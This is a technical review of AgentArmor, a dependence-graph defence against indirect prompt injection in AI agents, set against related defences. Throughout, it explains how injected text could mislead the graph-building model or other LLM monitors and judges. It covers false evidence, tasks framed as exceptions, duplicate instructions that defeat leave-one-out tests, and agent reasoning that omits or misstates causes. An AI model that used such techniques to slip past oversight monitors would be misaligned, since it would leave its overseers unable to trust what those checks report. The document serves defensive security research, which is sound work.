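Song, Du and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *GRAD*, where they adapted AgentArmor to three other datasets as a baseline for their own detector. They had to assume the contents of its property registry, which stores security labels for tools and data. On one dataset, their version caught 98.9% of attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps, but it also flagged 91.4% of harmless runs. On the second, it flagged 69.5% of harmless runs and 64.9% of harmful ones, and on the third it flagged every run.

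These results are weak evidence of how well AgentArmor handles the attacks it was built for, because the datasets include threats other than indirect prompt injection and a poorly filled registry could by itself cause most of the false alarms. But the results suggest that an operator can't expect the published false positive rate without careful labelling.

### Attacks on the agent, not on the graph builder

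All nine attack types are designed to make the agent obey injected instructions. The graph builder also reads the injected text, but none of the attacks is designed to influence the graph it builds. To get past AgentArmor, an attacker must get the agent to make a tool call and the builder to attribute that call to the user. A test with the standard attacks measures how often the builder makes this misattribution by accident.

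In the earlier version, Wang, Liu and colleagues warned that an attacker could write a prompt to disrupt the dependency reasoning and produce false dependencies. When they compared methods of inferring dependencies, they marked their own as offering no defence against adaptive attacks. The 3% was therefore measured against attackers who don't know that AgentArmor is there.

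## How can injected text mislead the model that builds the graph?

Injected text can mislead AgentArmor's graph builder by including an instruction that the builder follows, or false evidence that leads it to pick the wrong cause for a tool call. Both kinds of attack work on other language models that judge or monitor agents, but nobody appears to have measured how often they work on a graph builder.

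### What the builder reads

AgentArmor runs the builder before each tool call. Wang, Liu and colleagues print the builder's prompt, which contains the user's request, the observations so far, the agent's latest stated reasoning and the proposed call. The builder writes a short explanation and returns a list of causes, each either the user's request or a particular observation. It does this for the choice of tool and again for the arguments.

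The list of observations is the most direct route for an attacker. Plain-text tags mark where each part of the prompt begins and ends, but the builder, like the agent, may still treat a sentence in an email as part of its own instructions. Text that enters the trace early stays on the list, so the builder rereads it when judging every later call. The builder's prompt doesn't warn it against being misled by instructions in the injected text, although the team put such a warning in the prompt for the model that decides whether an attack succeeded.

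In the Alex example, the email caused the payment. The attacker needs the builder to leave out the email and name only the user's request as the cause, so that the payment inherits the request's high integrity. Naming both wouldn't help the attacker, because the join rule would still give the payment the email's low integrity.

A builder that never follows injected instructions could still attribute an injected action to the user. Its prompt makes exceptions for observations that only supply a value or only settle a condition the user set, and in those cases the builder should attribute the choice of tool to the user. These rules are sensible for traces without injected text, but applying them requires judging what a text means. An attacker can try to write the text so that the injected action looks like one of the exceptions.

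Injected text can also mislead the builder through the agent's stated reasoning, because a hijacked agent may describe the attacker's demand as part of its job. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) gives several examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while collecting customer reviews, mistook an injected notice for a genuine policy announcement that was blocking the page. The reasoning model R1 described a planted button as a way to reveal content. GPT-5 clicked on an injected link without writing any reasoning. In the first two cases, a builder would receive the attacker's framing in the agent's own words, and in the third it would have no reasoning to read.

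Finally, injected text could corrupt the integrity labels that AgentArmor keeps for tools and data in its property registry. Operators can write these labels by hand or have software generate them. When a new tool or data item appears during a run, a runtime labeller reads the tool's description or the observation and assigns a label without human review. Tool outputs have low integrity by default, but outputs from official or internal tools get higher labels. A tool with a misleading description could therefore receive too high a label, and a bad call could pass even if every edge in the graph were correct. The labeller also checks tool descriptions for injections, but Wang, Liu and colleagues give no test results for that check.

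### Nothing to compare the graph with

Wang, Li and Tian criticize this design in their May 2026 paper on AgentArmor's successor. They argue that injected content can manipulate the builder into making wrong attributions, and that a single graph then records them with nothing to show they are wrong. A compiler's graph doesn't have this problem, because anyone can check an edge against the program text. The only support for an edge in AgentArmor's graph is an explanation that the builder wrote after reading the same email.

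Their remedy is to build a second graph without untrusted text. Their own system also limits its reliance on the builder by having its checker search the original observations instead of the builder's summaries. But they didn't test an attack aimed at a builder, so they base the criticism on reasoning about the design and give no error rate.

The AgentArmor paper contradicts itself on whether adaptive attacks can defeat its system. In their review of earlier defences, Wang, Liu and colleagues call the system "insensitive to adaptive attacks and zero-day attacks". In their limitations section, they concede that nobody can fully guarantee the model's dependency reasoning, so attackers may get past it. An appendix table comparing four methods likewise gives the one they use, a language-model judge, a "no" for adaptive attacks. Only the method based on the model's internal attention scores gets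 a "yes", but the table rates its utility low. They chose the judge because it was the only one of the four that could handle special cases such as conditional and delegated instructions.

The first claim is defensible if the attacker only rewords an instruction, since labels don't depend on wording. But an attacker who aims text at the builder is trying to change the graph itself. In the same review, the team criticises prompt-based defences for relying on a language model that adaptive prompts can target, and AgentArmor's builder has the same weakness.

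### Is a builder harder to fool than an agent?

The model that builds the graph is probably harder to mislead than the agent, because it answers a narrower question, can't take actions, and can run on a different model. It also did well in AgentArmor's tests.

The narrow question limits the damage, because a misled builder can return a wrong list of causes but can't send an email or make a payment itself. The builder may still be easy to mislead, though. In *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025), prompts hidden in exam files changed models' answers even to simple multiple-choice questions.

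In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) asked an even narrower question, whether a text contained an injection. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, and it caught only about 61 of about 210 malicious texts. Biswas then added a short instruction addressed to the judge to each text. The judge now missed 31 of the attacks it had caught, roughly half, and caught 10 that it had missed. Biswas ran the same test on two classifiers that output a score and can't follow instructions. Both still caught every attack they had caught before, and each caught more than 100 extra, probably because the added instruction itself looked like an attack.

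Search can find more effective instructions than Biswas's simple one. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested attacks on five model judges across four tasks. An adaptive search, which improves the text over many attempts, was the most effective method on four of the judges. On the fifth, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a plain command did slightly better, at 60.1% against 58.2%. The highest success rate was 73.8%, reported for Gemma-3-4B-Instruct in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey that covers the same experiment. The survey also cites optimized injections that succeeded 89% to 99% of the time. These results are mostly for small models scoring answers, so the percentages may not apply to a strong model tracing causes. In the five-judge experiment, attacks also worked considerably better in the judge's system prompt than in the content it judged,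 and someone attacking a graph builder normally controls only the content.

As for taking no actions, the builder doesn't need tools to do harm, because the agent has them and the builder's answer helps decide whether a call runs. What this separation gives the defender is a second hurdle, so the chance of a successful attack is a product:

P(success) = P(agent obeys) × P(builder errs | agent obeys).

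Suppose an injection hijacks the agent in 40 of 100 runs. If the builder misattributes 7% of the hijacked calls, about three attacks succeed. If the injected text also misleads the builder half the time, 20 succeed. A text that both hijacks the agent and misleads the builder may be difficult to write, and the extra material could make the agent less likely to obey. But the probabilities of hijacking the agent and misleading the builder can't be treated as independent, since the same attacker writes the text for both models and can keep revising it.

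Running the builder on a different model should help if the two models fail on different texts. Some evidence suggests that the choice of model matters. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that read an agent's unfinished reasoning and predict whether it will follow an injection. The researchers estimated the best possible score for each prediction by rerunning the agent several times from the same point. Monitors built on cheaper models fell significantly short of that score in all 15 comparisons, while those built on stronger models did so in only 3 of 18. However, the researchers told the monitors what the injected instruction was, which a graph builder has to work out for itself, and none of the injected text was written to deceive a monitor.

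The good test results are the weakest of the four points, because all the injections were written to target the agent, not the model that builds the graph. Success against one kind of attack doesn't always predict success against another. At a fixed threshold, Biswas's judge missed 8% of jailbreak prompts but 80.5% of instructions hidden in documents that changed the model's task. A better threshold would have caught more of these instructions, because the judge's scores still separated most of them from harmless documents. But an operator who had tuned the judge on familiar attacks wouldn't have known the threshold was wrong.

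Defenders can reduce some judges' exposure to injected text by showing them less. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of judges that check an agent's calls before they run, defines a judge's prompt-injection surface as the fraction of its input that an attacker may control. A judge that sees only a fixed policy and the proposed call has almost no such surface. It has less information, but it can still decide whether a payment breaks the policy without reading the mailbox. Defenders can't do the same for a graph builder, because it has to read the emails, or at least a summary of them, to decide which one caused the payment.

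### How far stated reasoning can be trusted

The builder uses the agent's reasoning as a clue to what caused a call, which works only if the reasoning mentions the real cause. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that audits based on stated reasoning are unsound if that reasoning doesn't reflect the model's actual computation. It cites experiments in which biased prompts led models to write plausible explanations that left out the bias.

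For a graph builder, it matters whether the reasoning acknowledges the influence of all sources equally often. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving 15 open-weight models a cue about someone's preferences, such as their political views, with identical text either in the user's message or in a tool's output. Among the answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. This rate was lower in every model when the cue came from a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B).

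Instructions didn't reliably close the gap. A system prompt that asked models to attribute information to its source narrowed it for just seven of the 15 models, in some cases only because they had become less open about cues from the user. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. The cues were preferences, not injected orders, so the exact rates may not apply to hijacked agents. But the bias helps attackers, because the reasoning is least informative about tool outputs, where injections arrive.

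Reasoning can also contain false statements, and models that judge agents often accept them. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) took 800 recorded runs of web agents and rewrote the stated reasoning, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. Nine models then judged whether the agent had completed its task. In one run, the agent had picked the wrong check-in date, and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict from failure to success when the rewritten reasoning included a false claim that the date was right. When the rewritten reasoning described progress the agent had not made, GPT-4o reversed 41.8% of its correct failure verdicts, and its false positive rate rose by 27 percentage points.

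Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning cut that rise to 18 points for GPT-4o. For both o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, it cut a rise of 7.5 points to 3. Removing the reasoning altogether prevents false reasoning from misleading the judges, but they then recognized fewer of the real successes, up to 13 percentage points fewer for o4-mini. This experiment overstates what an injection can do, since the researchers wrote the false reasoning themselves, whereas an attacker has to get the agent to write it. The judges were also assessing whether the agent succeeded, not tracing causes. But they accepted claims that the recorded actions plainly contradicted, and a graph builder often has no record to check a claim against, because the link it is looking for was inside the model.

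It would be wrong to conclude that reasoning is worthless as evidence. Jia and colleagues replayed AgentDojo runs up to the moment when the agent first read an injection, and then let the agent finish each run several times. Let p(s) be the probability that the agent obeys from starting point s, and ȳ the overall share of runs in which it obeys. The share of the variation in outcomes that is already settled at the moment of reading is

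V = Var[p(s)] / ȳ(1 − ȳ).

V is 1 if each starting point always leads to the same outcome, and 0 if every starting point has the same chance of a hijack. For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 with reasoning off and 0.62 with it on, so part of the decision had moved into the reasoning. In the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning resolved 36% of the remaining uncertainty about the outcome, and the first 70% resolved 62%. A graph builder that ignores the reasoning loses information about why the agent acted, but reading it exposes the builder to text that the attacker may have shaped.

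### Is an injection-proof builder impossible?

Wang, Li and Tian make the stronger claim, in passing, that it is "information-theoretically impossible" to make the graph builder immune to injection. They offer no proof, and the claim doesn't follow from the builder reading untrusted text by itself.

They do have a sound argument about the opposite case. Let U be the user's request, X the injected text and G the graph that a model produces. If the model sees U but never X, and nothing else it sees depends on X, then G can't carry any information about X beyond what U already carries:

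I(G; X | U) = 0.

A builder that reads X loses this protection, because its graph can depend on X. But a correct graph has to depend on X, since it should contain an edge from the email if and only if the email caused the call. An attacker can therefore always influence the graph of a useful builder, but that influence doesn't necessarily make the graph wrong. For example, a simple program that searches every observation for the account number used in a payment reads untrusted text, but no instruction in an email can change how it searches. An attacker could still cause errors by planting the same number in several places, but that attack is much more limited.

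Missing evidence in the trace places an information-theoretic limit on how accurate the graph can be. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the rent, and an email from the landlord asks for the same payment. The trace could be identical whether the agent acted on the user's request or on the email. Any builder that sees only the trace must return the same graph in both cases, or guess, so it will sometimes be wrong. This limit exists even without an attacker, but an attacker can exploit it by making an injected action resemble something the user might have wanted.

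A language model that reads untrusted text also can't be guaranteed to answer correctly, since nobody knows how to prove this for every possible text. Formal work therefore assumes the worst case. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) verifies agents in which a quarantined model processes untrusted data, and lets the attacker choose that model's answer. Under the same assumption, AgentArmor's checks on inferred edges would give no protection, because the attacker could attribute every call to the user. This rules out any security proof that relies on the builder's answers, but it doesn't show how often a real builder would fail.

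### The missing measurement

To measure how often a builder makes mistakes when injected text targets it, researchers would need traces in which they know what caused each call. *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of hijacked agent runs with labels for individual steps, could be a starting point. Researchers could build each graph twice, with and without text addressed to the builder, and count the edges that change, much as Biswas did with his judge's verdicts.

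That would give the builder's error rate on fixed traces. The rate of successful attacks also depends on whether the longer text still hijacks the agent, so the researchers would have to rerun the agent with the new text. They would need more than one run per case, because when Jia and colleagues ran the same task twice with reasoning switched on, the two outcomes disagreed in up to 35% of cases.

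## What attribution errors result, and what does each one cause?

An attribution error is an edge in the dependence graph that is missing, invented, of the wrong kind, or drawn from the wrong source. Some of these errors let an attack through, and others block a legitimate action. Many have no effect, because AgentArmor's rules check the nodes' final labels, and a wrong edge often produces the same label as the right one.

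### The errors in the Alex example

AgentArmor gives every node a low, mid or high integrity label, and under the join rule a node takes the lowest label among its sources. In the Alex example, the user's request has high integrity and the email has low integrity. A correct graph has edges from the email to the tool name `create_trans` and to its receiver and amount arguments, so all three nodes are labeled low.

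Wang, Liu and colleagues' published rule for this example blocks the payment if any argument has mid or low integrity, but it doesn't test the tool name. The table below compares it with a stricter rule that does.

| What the builder records | Tool name | Receiver | Amount | Printed rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct graph | low | low | low | block | block |
| No source for any node | high | high | high | allow | allow |
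| The user as the source of the receiver | low | high | low | block | block |
| The user as the source of both arguments | low | high | high | allow | block |
| The user as the source of all three nodes | high | high | high | allow | allow |
| A trusted contact list as the source of both arguments | low | high | high | allow | block |
| The user as the source of the tool name only | high | low | low | block | block |
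| A payment the user asked for, with the email wrongly added as a source of the amount | high | high | low | block | block |

The label rules don't cover nodes with no incoming edges, so the second row assumes that these nodes get the registry's default label, which is high for tool names and arguments. A default of low would be safer, since a tool call with no cause in the graph is a sign that the builder has failed.

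A safer default wouldn't help when the builder names the user as the source instead of the email, because the graph then looks complete. Part of this mistake could easily happen without manipulation. The user asked for emails from Alex, so a builder looking for the origin of `receiver="Alex"` will find the name in the user's message. AgentArmor would still block the payment, because the ten dollars appear only in the email. If the tool took a receiver but no amount, this error alone would get the call past the printed rule.

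If a rule checks only labels, confusing two observations changes the verdict only when their labels differ. Suppose the arguments came from a stranger's email. If the builder attributes them to another stranger's email, every label stays low, although anyone investigating the incident would look at the wrong message. If it attributes them to a trusted contact list, their labels become high. Other rules require a particular source, so confusing two untrusted observations can also change the verdict. In an example from Wang, Li and Tian, an agent books a flight using a code that an attacker planted in a hotel listing. If a builder attributed the code to the flight search, the booking would satisfy a rule that flight codes must come from that search.

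In the seventh row, the builder records a control dependency as a data dependency. It attributes the payment to the user's request and only the payment details to the email. Both rules still block the call because the arguments are labelled low. But a rule that lets an agent pay a bill from a file must accept untrusted arguments, and then only the label on the tool name can show that a stranger demanded the payment. That label is also the only evidence when a tool takes no arguments, such as a command to empty the mailbox, so a rule that tests only arguments could never block the call.

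The opposite confusion hurts legitimate users. If an agent looks up an address and sends a reminder to it, the lookup should have an edge only to the address. If the graph builder also records the lookup as the reason for sending the reminder, the tool name inherits the lookup's low label.

### Why missing edges and extra edges have opposite effects

The rule for combining labels can be written as

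integrity(n) = min { integrity(s) : s is a source of n }.

Adding a source can lower this minimum but never raise it, so an attacker trying to pass the test gains nothing if the builder credits the user as well as the email. That attacker needs every low edge into a tested node to be missing from the graph. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working needs just one invented low edge.

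Suppose the builder gets each node wrong 10% of the time, independently, and the rule tests all three nodes. A malicious payment passes only if all three are wrong (0.1% of the time), while a legitimate payment fails if any one is wrong (27% of the time). In practice the errors won't be independent, because the builder infers all three nodes from the same text, and an email that causes an error about the receiver will probably cause one about the amount too. If the errors always occur together, both rates are 10%. Testing several nodes therefore protects least against text written to cause these errors.

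Confidentiality labels have the same asymmetry, except that the join keeps the highest label instead of the lowest. A missing edge from a secret file can let its contents leak, while a false one can block a harmless email.

An attacker could exploit invented edges, for example by sending an email that asks for something the user is likely to request anyway. If the builder lists the email as a second cause, AgentArmor stops the user's own action. Wang, Liu and colleagues list denial of service as a limitation for a different reason. Their graph has no action for ending a run, so it can't represent an attack that makes the agent stop.

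### How one early error spreads

Suppose an agent stores an account number for Alex with `save_contact`, retrieves it with `find_contact`, and sends money to it with `create_trans`. Suppose also that the retrieved record keeps the stored number's label. AgentArmor's property registry can pass labels through a tool's side effects in this way, for instance to the folder that `git_clone` creates when it copies a code repository.

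| Node | Number from an email, correct graph | Number from an email, credited to the user | Number from the user, email wrongly added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account number in `save_contact` | low | high | low |
| Record returned by `find_contact` | low | high | low |
| Receiver in `create_trans` | low: block | high: allow | low: block |

In the last two columns, the builder makes one mistake, at the first call, and every later edge is correct. The record did supply the receiver, so a reviewer who checked only the payment would find nothing wrong with its edges.

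The two mistakes differ in how easily the system can recover. When the builder examines the payment, the original email is still on its list of observations, so it could name the email as another source and make the receiver low again. If the builder has invented a low edge, nothing it adds later can raise the label. That requires an explicit exception, such as the user confirming the number.

AgentArmor labels tool outputs low by default. This would prevent the error in the middle column, because the retrieved record would be labeled low whatever the builder recorded about the first call. But the agent then couldn't pay any saved contact, even one the user had entered by hand.

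### How often models name the wrong source

Wang, Liu and colleagues report AgentArmor's results for whole runs, so their figures don't show how many edges were wrong. The closest measurement is in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark contains 1,396 questions about agents' actions, each with one correct source earlier in the trace. The main test used 1,041 of these questions. Given the trace and the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the correct source 60.4% of the time, the best result among the four commercial models tested. GPT-4.1 scored 57.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 40.5%.

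Claude Sonnet's accuracy varied widely with the type of question:

| Question | Correct source |
|---|---|
| What led to this unsafe action? | 98.8% |
| Where did this argument's value come from? | 67.7% |
| Which policy governed this action? | 54.3% |
| Which earlier failure led to this action? | 22.2% |

The first row is encouraging for graph builders because the traces come from AgentDojo and the model missed only about three of 249 sources. But the questions concern actions already known to be unsafe, whereas a graph builder has to work out which actions are unsafe, and the attacks don't target the model doing the attribution. The second row is closer to a graph builder's routine work because its traces come from ordinary customer-service tasks, and the model still named the wrong source for almost a third of the values.

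The rate of wrong verdicts would be lower than that, because many wrong sources have the right label. Liu and colleagues analysed the errors of their system, which ranks sources using small open-weight models and got only 36.5% of the argument questions right. In 73.3% of the errors, it chose a later mention of the value instead of its origin. In one trace, a tool first returned the ZIP code 77242 at step 12, but the system chose step 17, where the agent had reused it. If labels have spread correctly, both steps have the same label. The mistake becomes dangerous when the later mention is in a user message, for example when an agent reads out an address and the user repeats it to confirm it. The value then appears to come from a trusted source, although an outsider may have written it.

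*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both missing and invented links. It tested an auditor called NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of them designed so that untrusted text would influence a sensitive action. NeuroTaint examines finished traces. It first looks for similar wording or meaning and, if it finds none, asks a model whether the action would have happened without the text. It missed 13 of the 200 real links (6.5%) and reported 16 that didn't exist (8%).

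Ten of the misses involved text that the agent paraphrased repeatedly or retrieved after a delay. In the other three, the untrusted text changed the agent's actions without leaving recognizable wording in the arguments. Most of the false alarms occurred when the agent's output covered the same topic as an untrusted source or contained facts the model could produce without that source. None of these cases involved an attempt to deceive the auditor.

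Cai and colleagues also tested a baseline modelled on FIDES, which treats a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of influence. It missed 92 links and raised 106 false alarms. Forty of the misses came from four agent frameworks where the baseline flagged nothing, so it may not have been working there. The false alarms are more informative because they show how often untrusted text and a sensitive action appear in the same run without being connected.

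Ordinary errors like these affect attackers and legitimate users alike, whereas an attacker who writes text aimed at the builder chooses which way the error goes. An attacker can also exploit ordinary errors without giving the builder any instructions. If they know that builders match names against the user's request, they can pick a receiver the user is likely to have mentioned.

### When a call has no single cause

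Some disagreements about edges have no correct resolution. Two reviewers checked Liu and colleagues' benchmark, and at least one questioned the chosen source in 246 of the 1,396 cases (17.6%), even though each question specified which aspect of the action it was about. A later analysis found that all 246 cases had a plausible alternative source and that none was a clear labelling mistake.

The cause of a tool call is more ambiguous when the question doesn't specify which part of the call it is about. In one example, an airline's agent cancels a reservation. The decision to cancel depends on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's first message. AgentArmor handles this by using separate questions for the tool and its arguments.

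That separation doesn't settle how to attribute actions that depend on a condition. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to reschedule a pickup if a flight is more than two hours late, and otherwise to confirm it. The flight is three hours late, so the agent calls `reschedule_pickup`. In a program dependence graph, this call would have a control dependence on the flight's status. AgentArmor's prompt instead tells the graph builder to attribute conditional actions to the user, but in the case it describes, the condition changes only an argument, while here it changes the tool. If the status came from an untrusted page, the tool name would be rated low trust under the first approach and high trust under the second, and both are defensible.

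Redundant causes are just as hard to handle. In another AgentArmor example, the user asks the agent to save a document to the cloud, and a system message says to save all documents there. AgentArmor records both as causes, so the action takes the lower of the two labels. A counterfactual test would find no influence from the message, because the action would have happened without it, and would leave the label high. The verdict therefore depends on how a cause is defined, no matter how accurate the graph builder is.

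Removing sources one at a time can also hide a source's influence altogether. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which one agent's contribution to its team fell from 3 to 0 when measured this way, because other agents compensated for its absence. Two emails containing the same injected order would likewise each look irrelevant.

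Joint causes create the opposite problem. An agent might make a payment only because the user set a condition and an email met it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that when an outcome needs two steps, each looks fully responsible if the other is held fixed, so their separate effects add up to about twice the total effect. If the other step is allowed to vary, each can look irrelevant. NeuroTaint reports both sources in such cases, which is cautious for security but blocks more legitimate actions.

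Influence is also a matter of degree, whereas an edge is either present or absent. If an email raises the chance of a payment from 90% to 95%, someone has to decide whether to record an edge. Human labels don't remove this difficulty. Liu and colleagues define a source by what is visible in the trace and say that their labels don't establish what happened inside the model, so a graph builder can match every label and still be wrong about the cause.

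### Correct edges and wrong verdicts

As in the landlord example, a graph without errors can lead to harm if the user has delegated a decision to a document. Wang, Li and Tian describe a user who asks an agent to invite Alice to a code repository and says that her details are in a folder. An attacker has edited a file there to say that the agent should invite a different address. With or without the attack, the agent reads the file and passes an address from it to the invitation tool. The tools, edges and source types are the same in both runs, so no check based on them alone can tell the runs apart.

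By their count, about 40% of the tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended agent tasks, involve this kind of delegation. Only two of 60 samples were successful attacks that their system missed, largely because the agents refused the injected instructions or did something else that revealed the attack. They excluded those two from their reported results, arguing that the user had chosen to trust the file and that the agent had stayed within its authority.

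That argument works when a user says to invite whoever the file lists, but it is weaker here because the user named Alice. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Influence Is Not Authority* that when a user asks for a transfer to a named person, a tool may supply the account number but may not choose the recipient. On that view, the altered invitation is unauthorized, and the graph misses the violation because its edges record where the address came from but not whose address it is.

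The source itself may also be corrupt. If an attacker tampers with the flight search's database, a false flight code does come from the flight search, so it satisfies any rule that requires this source. Better attribution wouldn't help, because the attribution is already correct.

Correct edges can also cause false alarms. Ahad and colleagues built 24 matched cases, each with two versions. The agent carries out the same authorized action in both, but a value it needs comes from the user in one and from a legitimate tool in the other. They scored each version with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure, which compares how strongly the user's request and the untrusted text support a call. Moving the value to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. On average, this harmless change moved the score about twice as far as replacing the action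 with an unauthorized one. The measure correctly detected that the tool's output influenced the call, but the user wanted it to.

The table below covers errors in the graph and, in its last two rows, harm from a correct one.

| Error | Common causes | Effect on the verdict | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted edge missing | Paraphrase; influence that leaves no wording in the arguments | Allows an attack if no other low edge reaches a tested node | The attacker |
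| User named instead of an observation | A value that also appears in the request; text aimed at the builder | Allows an attack if it affects every tested node | The attacker |
| Wrong observation named | A value repeated in several places | None if the labels match; otherwise can allow an attack or block a legitimate call | The attacker, if the named source is trusted |
| Control recorded as data | Conditional instructions; an order that looks like supporting detail | Allows an attack if the rule accepts untrusted arguments | The attacker |
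| Data recorded as control | Lookups that the task requires | Blocks a legitimate call if the rule tests the tool name | Anyone who wants the task to fail |
| Untrusted edge invented | Similar topics; an email that asks for what the user also wants | Blocks a legitimate call, and often later ones | Anyone who wants the task to fail |
| None: the user delegated the decision | An altered document | Allows the attack or blocks the task, depending on the rule | The attacker, if the rule is lenient |
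| None: the intended source is corrupt | Tampering with the data behind a tool | Allows the attack if the rule accepts that source | The attacker |

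## Can influence be measured instead of asking a model to judge it?

Influence can be measured to some extent. The simplest way is to remove a text from the agent's context and check whether the agent still makes the same tool call. This test doesn't use a judge model that the injected text could mislead, but an attacker can defeat some versions of it, for example by planting the same instruction twice. The safest designs also have the agent choose its action again without the suspect text, so a wrong estimate may stop the user's task from being completed but doesn't let an attack through.

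### Running the model again on trusted text

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, looked for a way to give a model's output a better label than the join rule allows. They compare how likely the output is given the whole context with how likely it is given only the more trusted part. Let x be the prompt, C the documents in the context (emails, tool results, earlier outputs) and y the model's output. For a candidate label L′, let C′ contain only the documents whose label is L′ or less restrictive. The output qualifies for L′ if

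U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance set by the designer and U is the negative of perplexity, a measure of how surprising the output is to the model:

U(y | x, C) = −[ ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | x, C, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ]^(−1/|y|).

With only two labels, trusted and untrusted, this takes a single comparison. In the meeting-room example, a newsletter tainted an unrelated booking. Suppose the booking call has a perplexity of 1.10 given the full context and 1.13 without the newsletter. The increase of 0.03 is within a tolerance of 0.05, so the booking qualifies as trusted. A payment requested only in the newsletter would have a much higher perplexity without it, so it would stay untrusted.

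Injected text could distort this comparison, so the method doesn't rely on it for security. The method discards the original output, runs the model again on C′ alone, and returns the new output with the better label. The second run doesn't include the untrusted text, so the new label is correct even if the estimate of influence was wrong. An attacker can still affect which of the two outputs the system returns, but can't change the content of the trusted one.

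Measuring influence also worked much better than asking the model about it. In one test, each question came with 14 documents, giving more than 16,000 possible labels, and the method found exactly the right labels for 86% of the questions. When Siddiqui and colleagues instead asked Llama 2 which documents it had used, the 70-billion-parameter version was right 13% of the time and the 7-billion version 2%. News articles were harder, and the method found a better label, where one existed, in 57% of cases with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one. In 40 hand-written agent conversations, it assigned a better label than the baseline in more than 85% of cases.

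The method can't help when the agent needs the untrusted text. If a bill's amount appears only in an untrusted file, removing the file makes the payment much less likely, so the payment keeps its untrusted label.

### Hiding whatever seems irrelevant

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates influence before the agent acts. A screener picks out the parts of the history that the next step depends on, and the system joins their labels. The system then hides every part whose label is more restrictive than the joined label, and the agent chooses a tool call based on what remains. If the tool's policy doesn't permit the joined label, the user has to approve the call.

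One version of the screener is a language model, which reads the injected text much as AgentArmor's graph builder does, but an attacker gains much less by misleading it. If the screener leaves out every untrusted text, the system hides the malicious email from the agent. If it includes one, the system labels the agent's call untrusted and requires approval. The screener's mistakes therefore cause unnecessary approval requests or unfinished tasks, but they don't give an attacker's call a trusted label.

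The other version uses attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token as it writes a new one. The score for input token i and output token o is

score(i, o) = Σ |a · ∂loss/∂a|,

where a is the attention weight from o to i, and the sum covers all layers and attention heads. This approximates how much the model's loss on o would change if i were missing. A small neural network then uses the distribution of scores in each part of the history to decide whether the output depends on it. Zhong and colleagues trained this network on 40 labelled AgentDojo cases, and it reached 81% accuracy on test data. GPT-4o doesn't expose its attention weights, so a small open model read the agent's trace and supplied its own.

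The scores don't reliably distinguish text that a tool call depends on from unrelated text. In a preliminary check, 74% to 86% of the scores for unrelated text were below 0.2, but so were 14% of the scores for text that tool calls depended on in GPT-4o's traces and 44% in Claude's.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, both versions stopped every attack that broke the policy. One case fell outside the policy because the injection was in text labelled as the user's own. Without attacks, utility fell by 7.4% with the attention screener and by 10% with the language-model judge. The AgentArmor paper had rated the utility of attention-based tracking as low, but here it preserved slightly more utility than the judge. On the Slack tasks, which often require the agent to act on web pages, utility was only 33% with attention and 22% with the judge. In banking, the average run took 8.7 and 9.7 seconds, compared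 with 4.4 without a defence, and cost about twice as much.

### What attention and gradients can prove

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out how far attention can support conclusions about influence. In a standard transformer, a small change to a text can affect the output only if later positions attend to that text. But heavy attention doesn't prove influence, because a model can attend to a text without using it. Faint attention doesn't rule out influence either, since a larger change to the text could attract attention and alter the answer.

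Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. It then sets its threshold so that it misses, on average, no more than a chosen share of real influences. Xu and colleagues tested it on model calls from 2,103 families of open-source projects. With the limit at 1%, it missed about 1% of the inputs that had influenced the output and cleared 44% to 66% of those that hadn't, depending on the model. In an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack through an integrity policy. But the 1% limit depends on new calls resembling the ones used to set the threshold, and attackers have a strong incentive to write text that makes them differ.

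Storek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, use gradients to calculate an upper limit on how much information small changes to a text could carry to the output. They report near-perfect recall on tests of prompt injection and privacy leaks, and their method matched or exceeded a GPT-5.5 judge while using up to 81 times fewer tokens. However, Xu and colleagues proved that such measures shrink in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives its output. A text that makes the agent's next step certain can therefore appear to have no influence. In a two-token example, the gradient is about 0.00000004, yet changing the text reverses the answer.

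### How NeuroTaint follows text through paraphrase and memory

NeuroTaint, the auditor that Cai and colleagues built for finished traces, looks for three kinds of flow:

- **Explicit content propagation:** text from the source appears in the arguments of a later call, perhaps reworded. In one example, a hidden instruction on a web page makes a research agent include a patient's cancer treatment in a memo.
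- **Implicit control influence:** the source changes which tool the agent calls, or whether it calls one, but leaves no text in the arguments.
- **Asynchronous provenance reuse:** the text goes into stored memory and influences a later session.

The paper's main example of implicit control influence doesn't fit the definition. In it, a poisoned search result tells an agent to send its findings to a web address, and that address then appears in the call, where a simple text search would find it.

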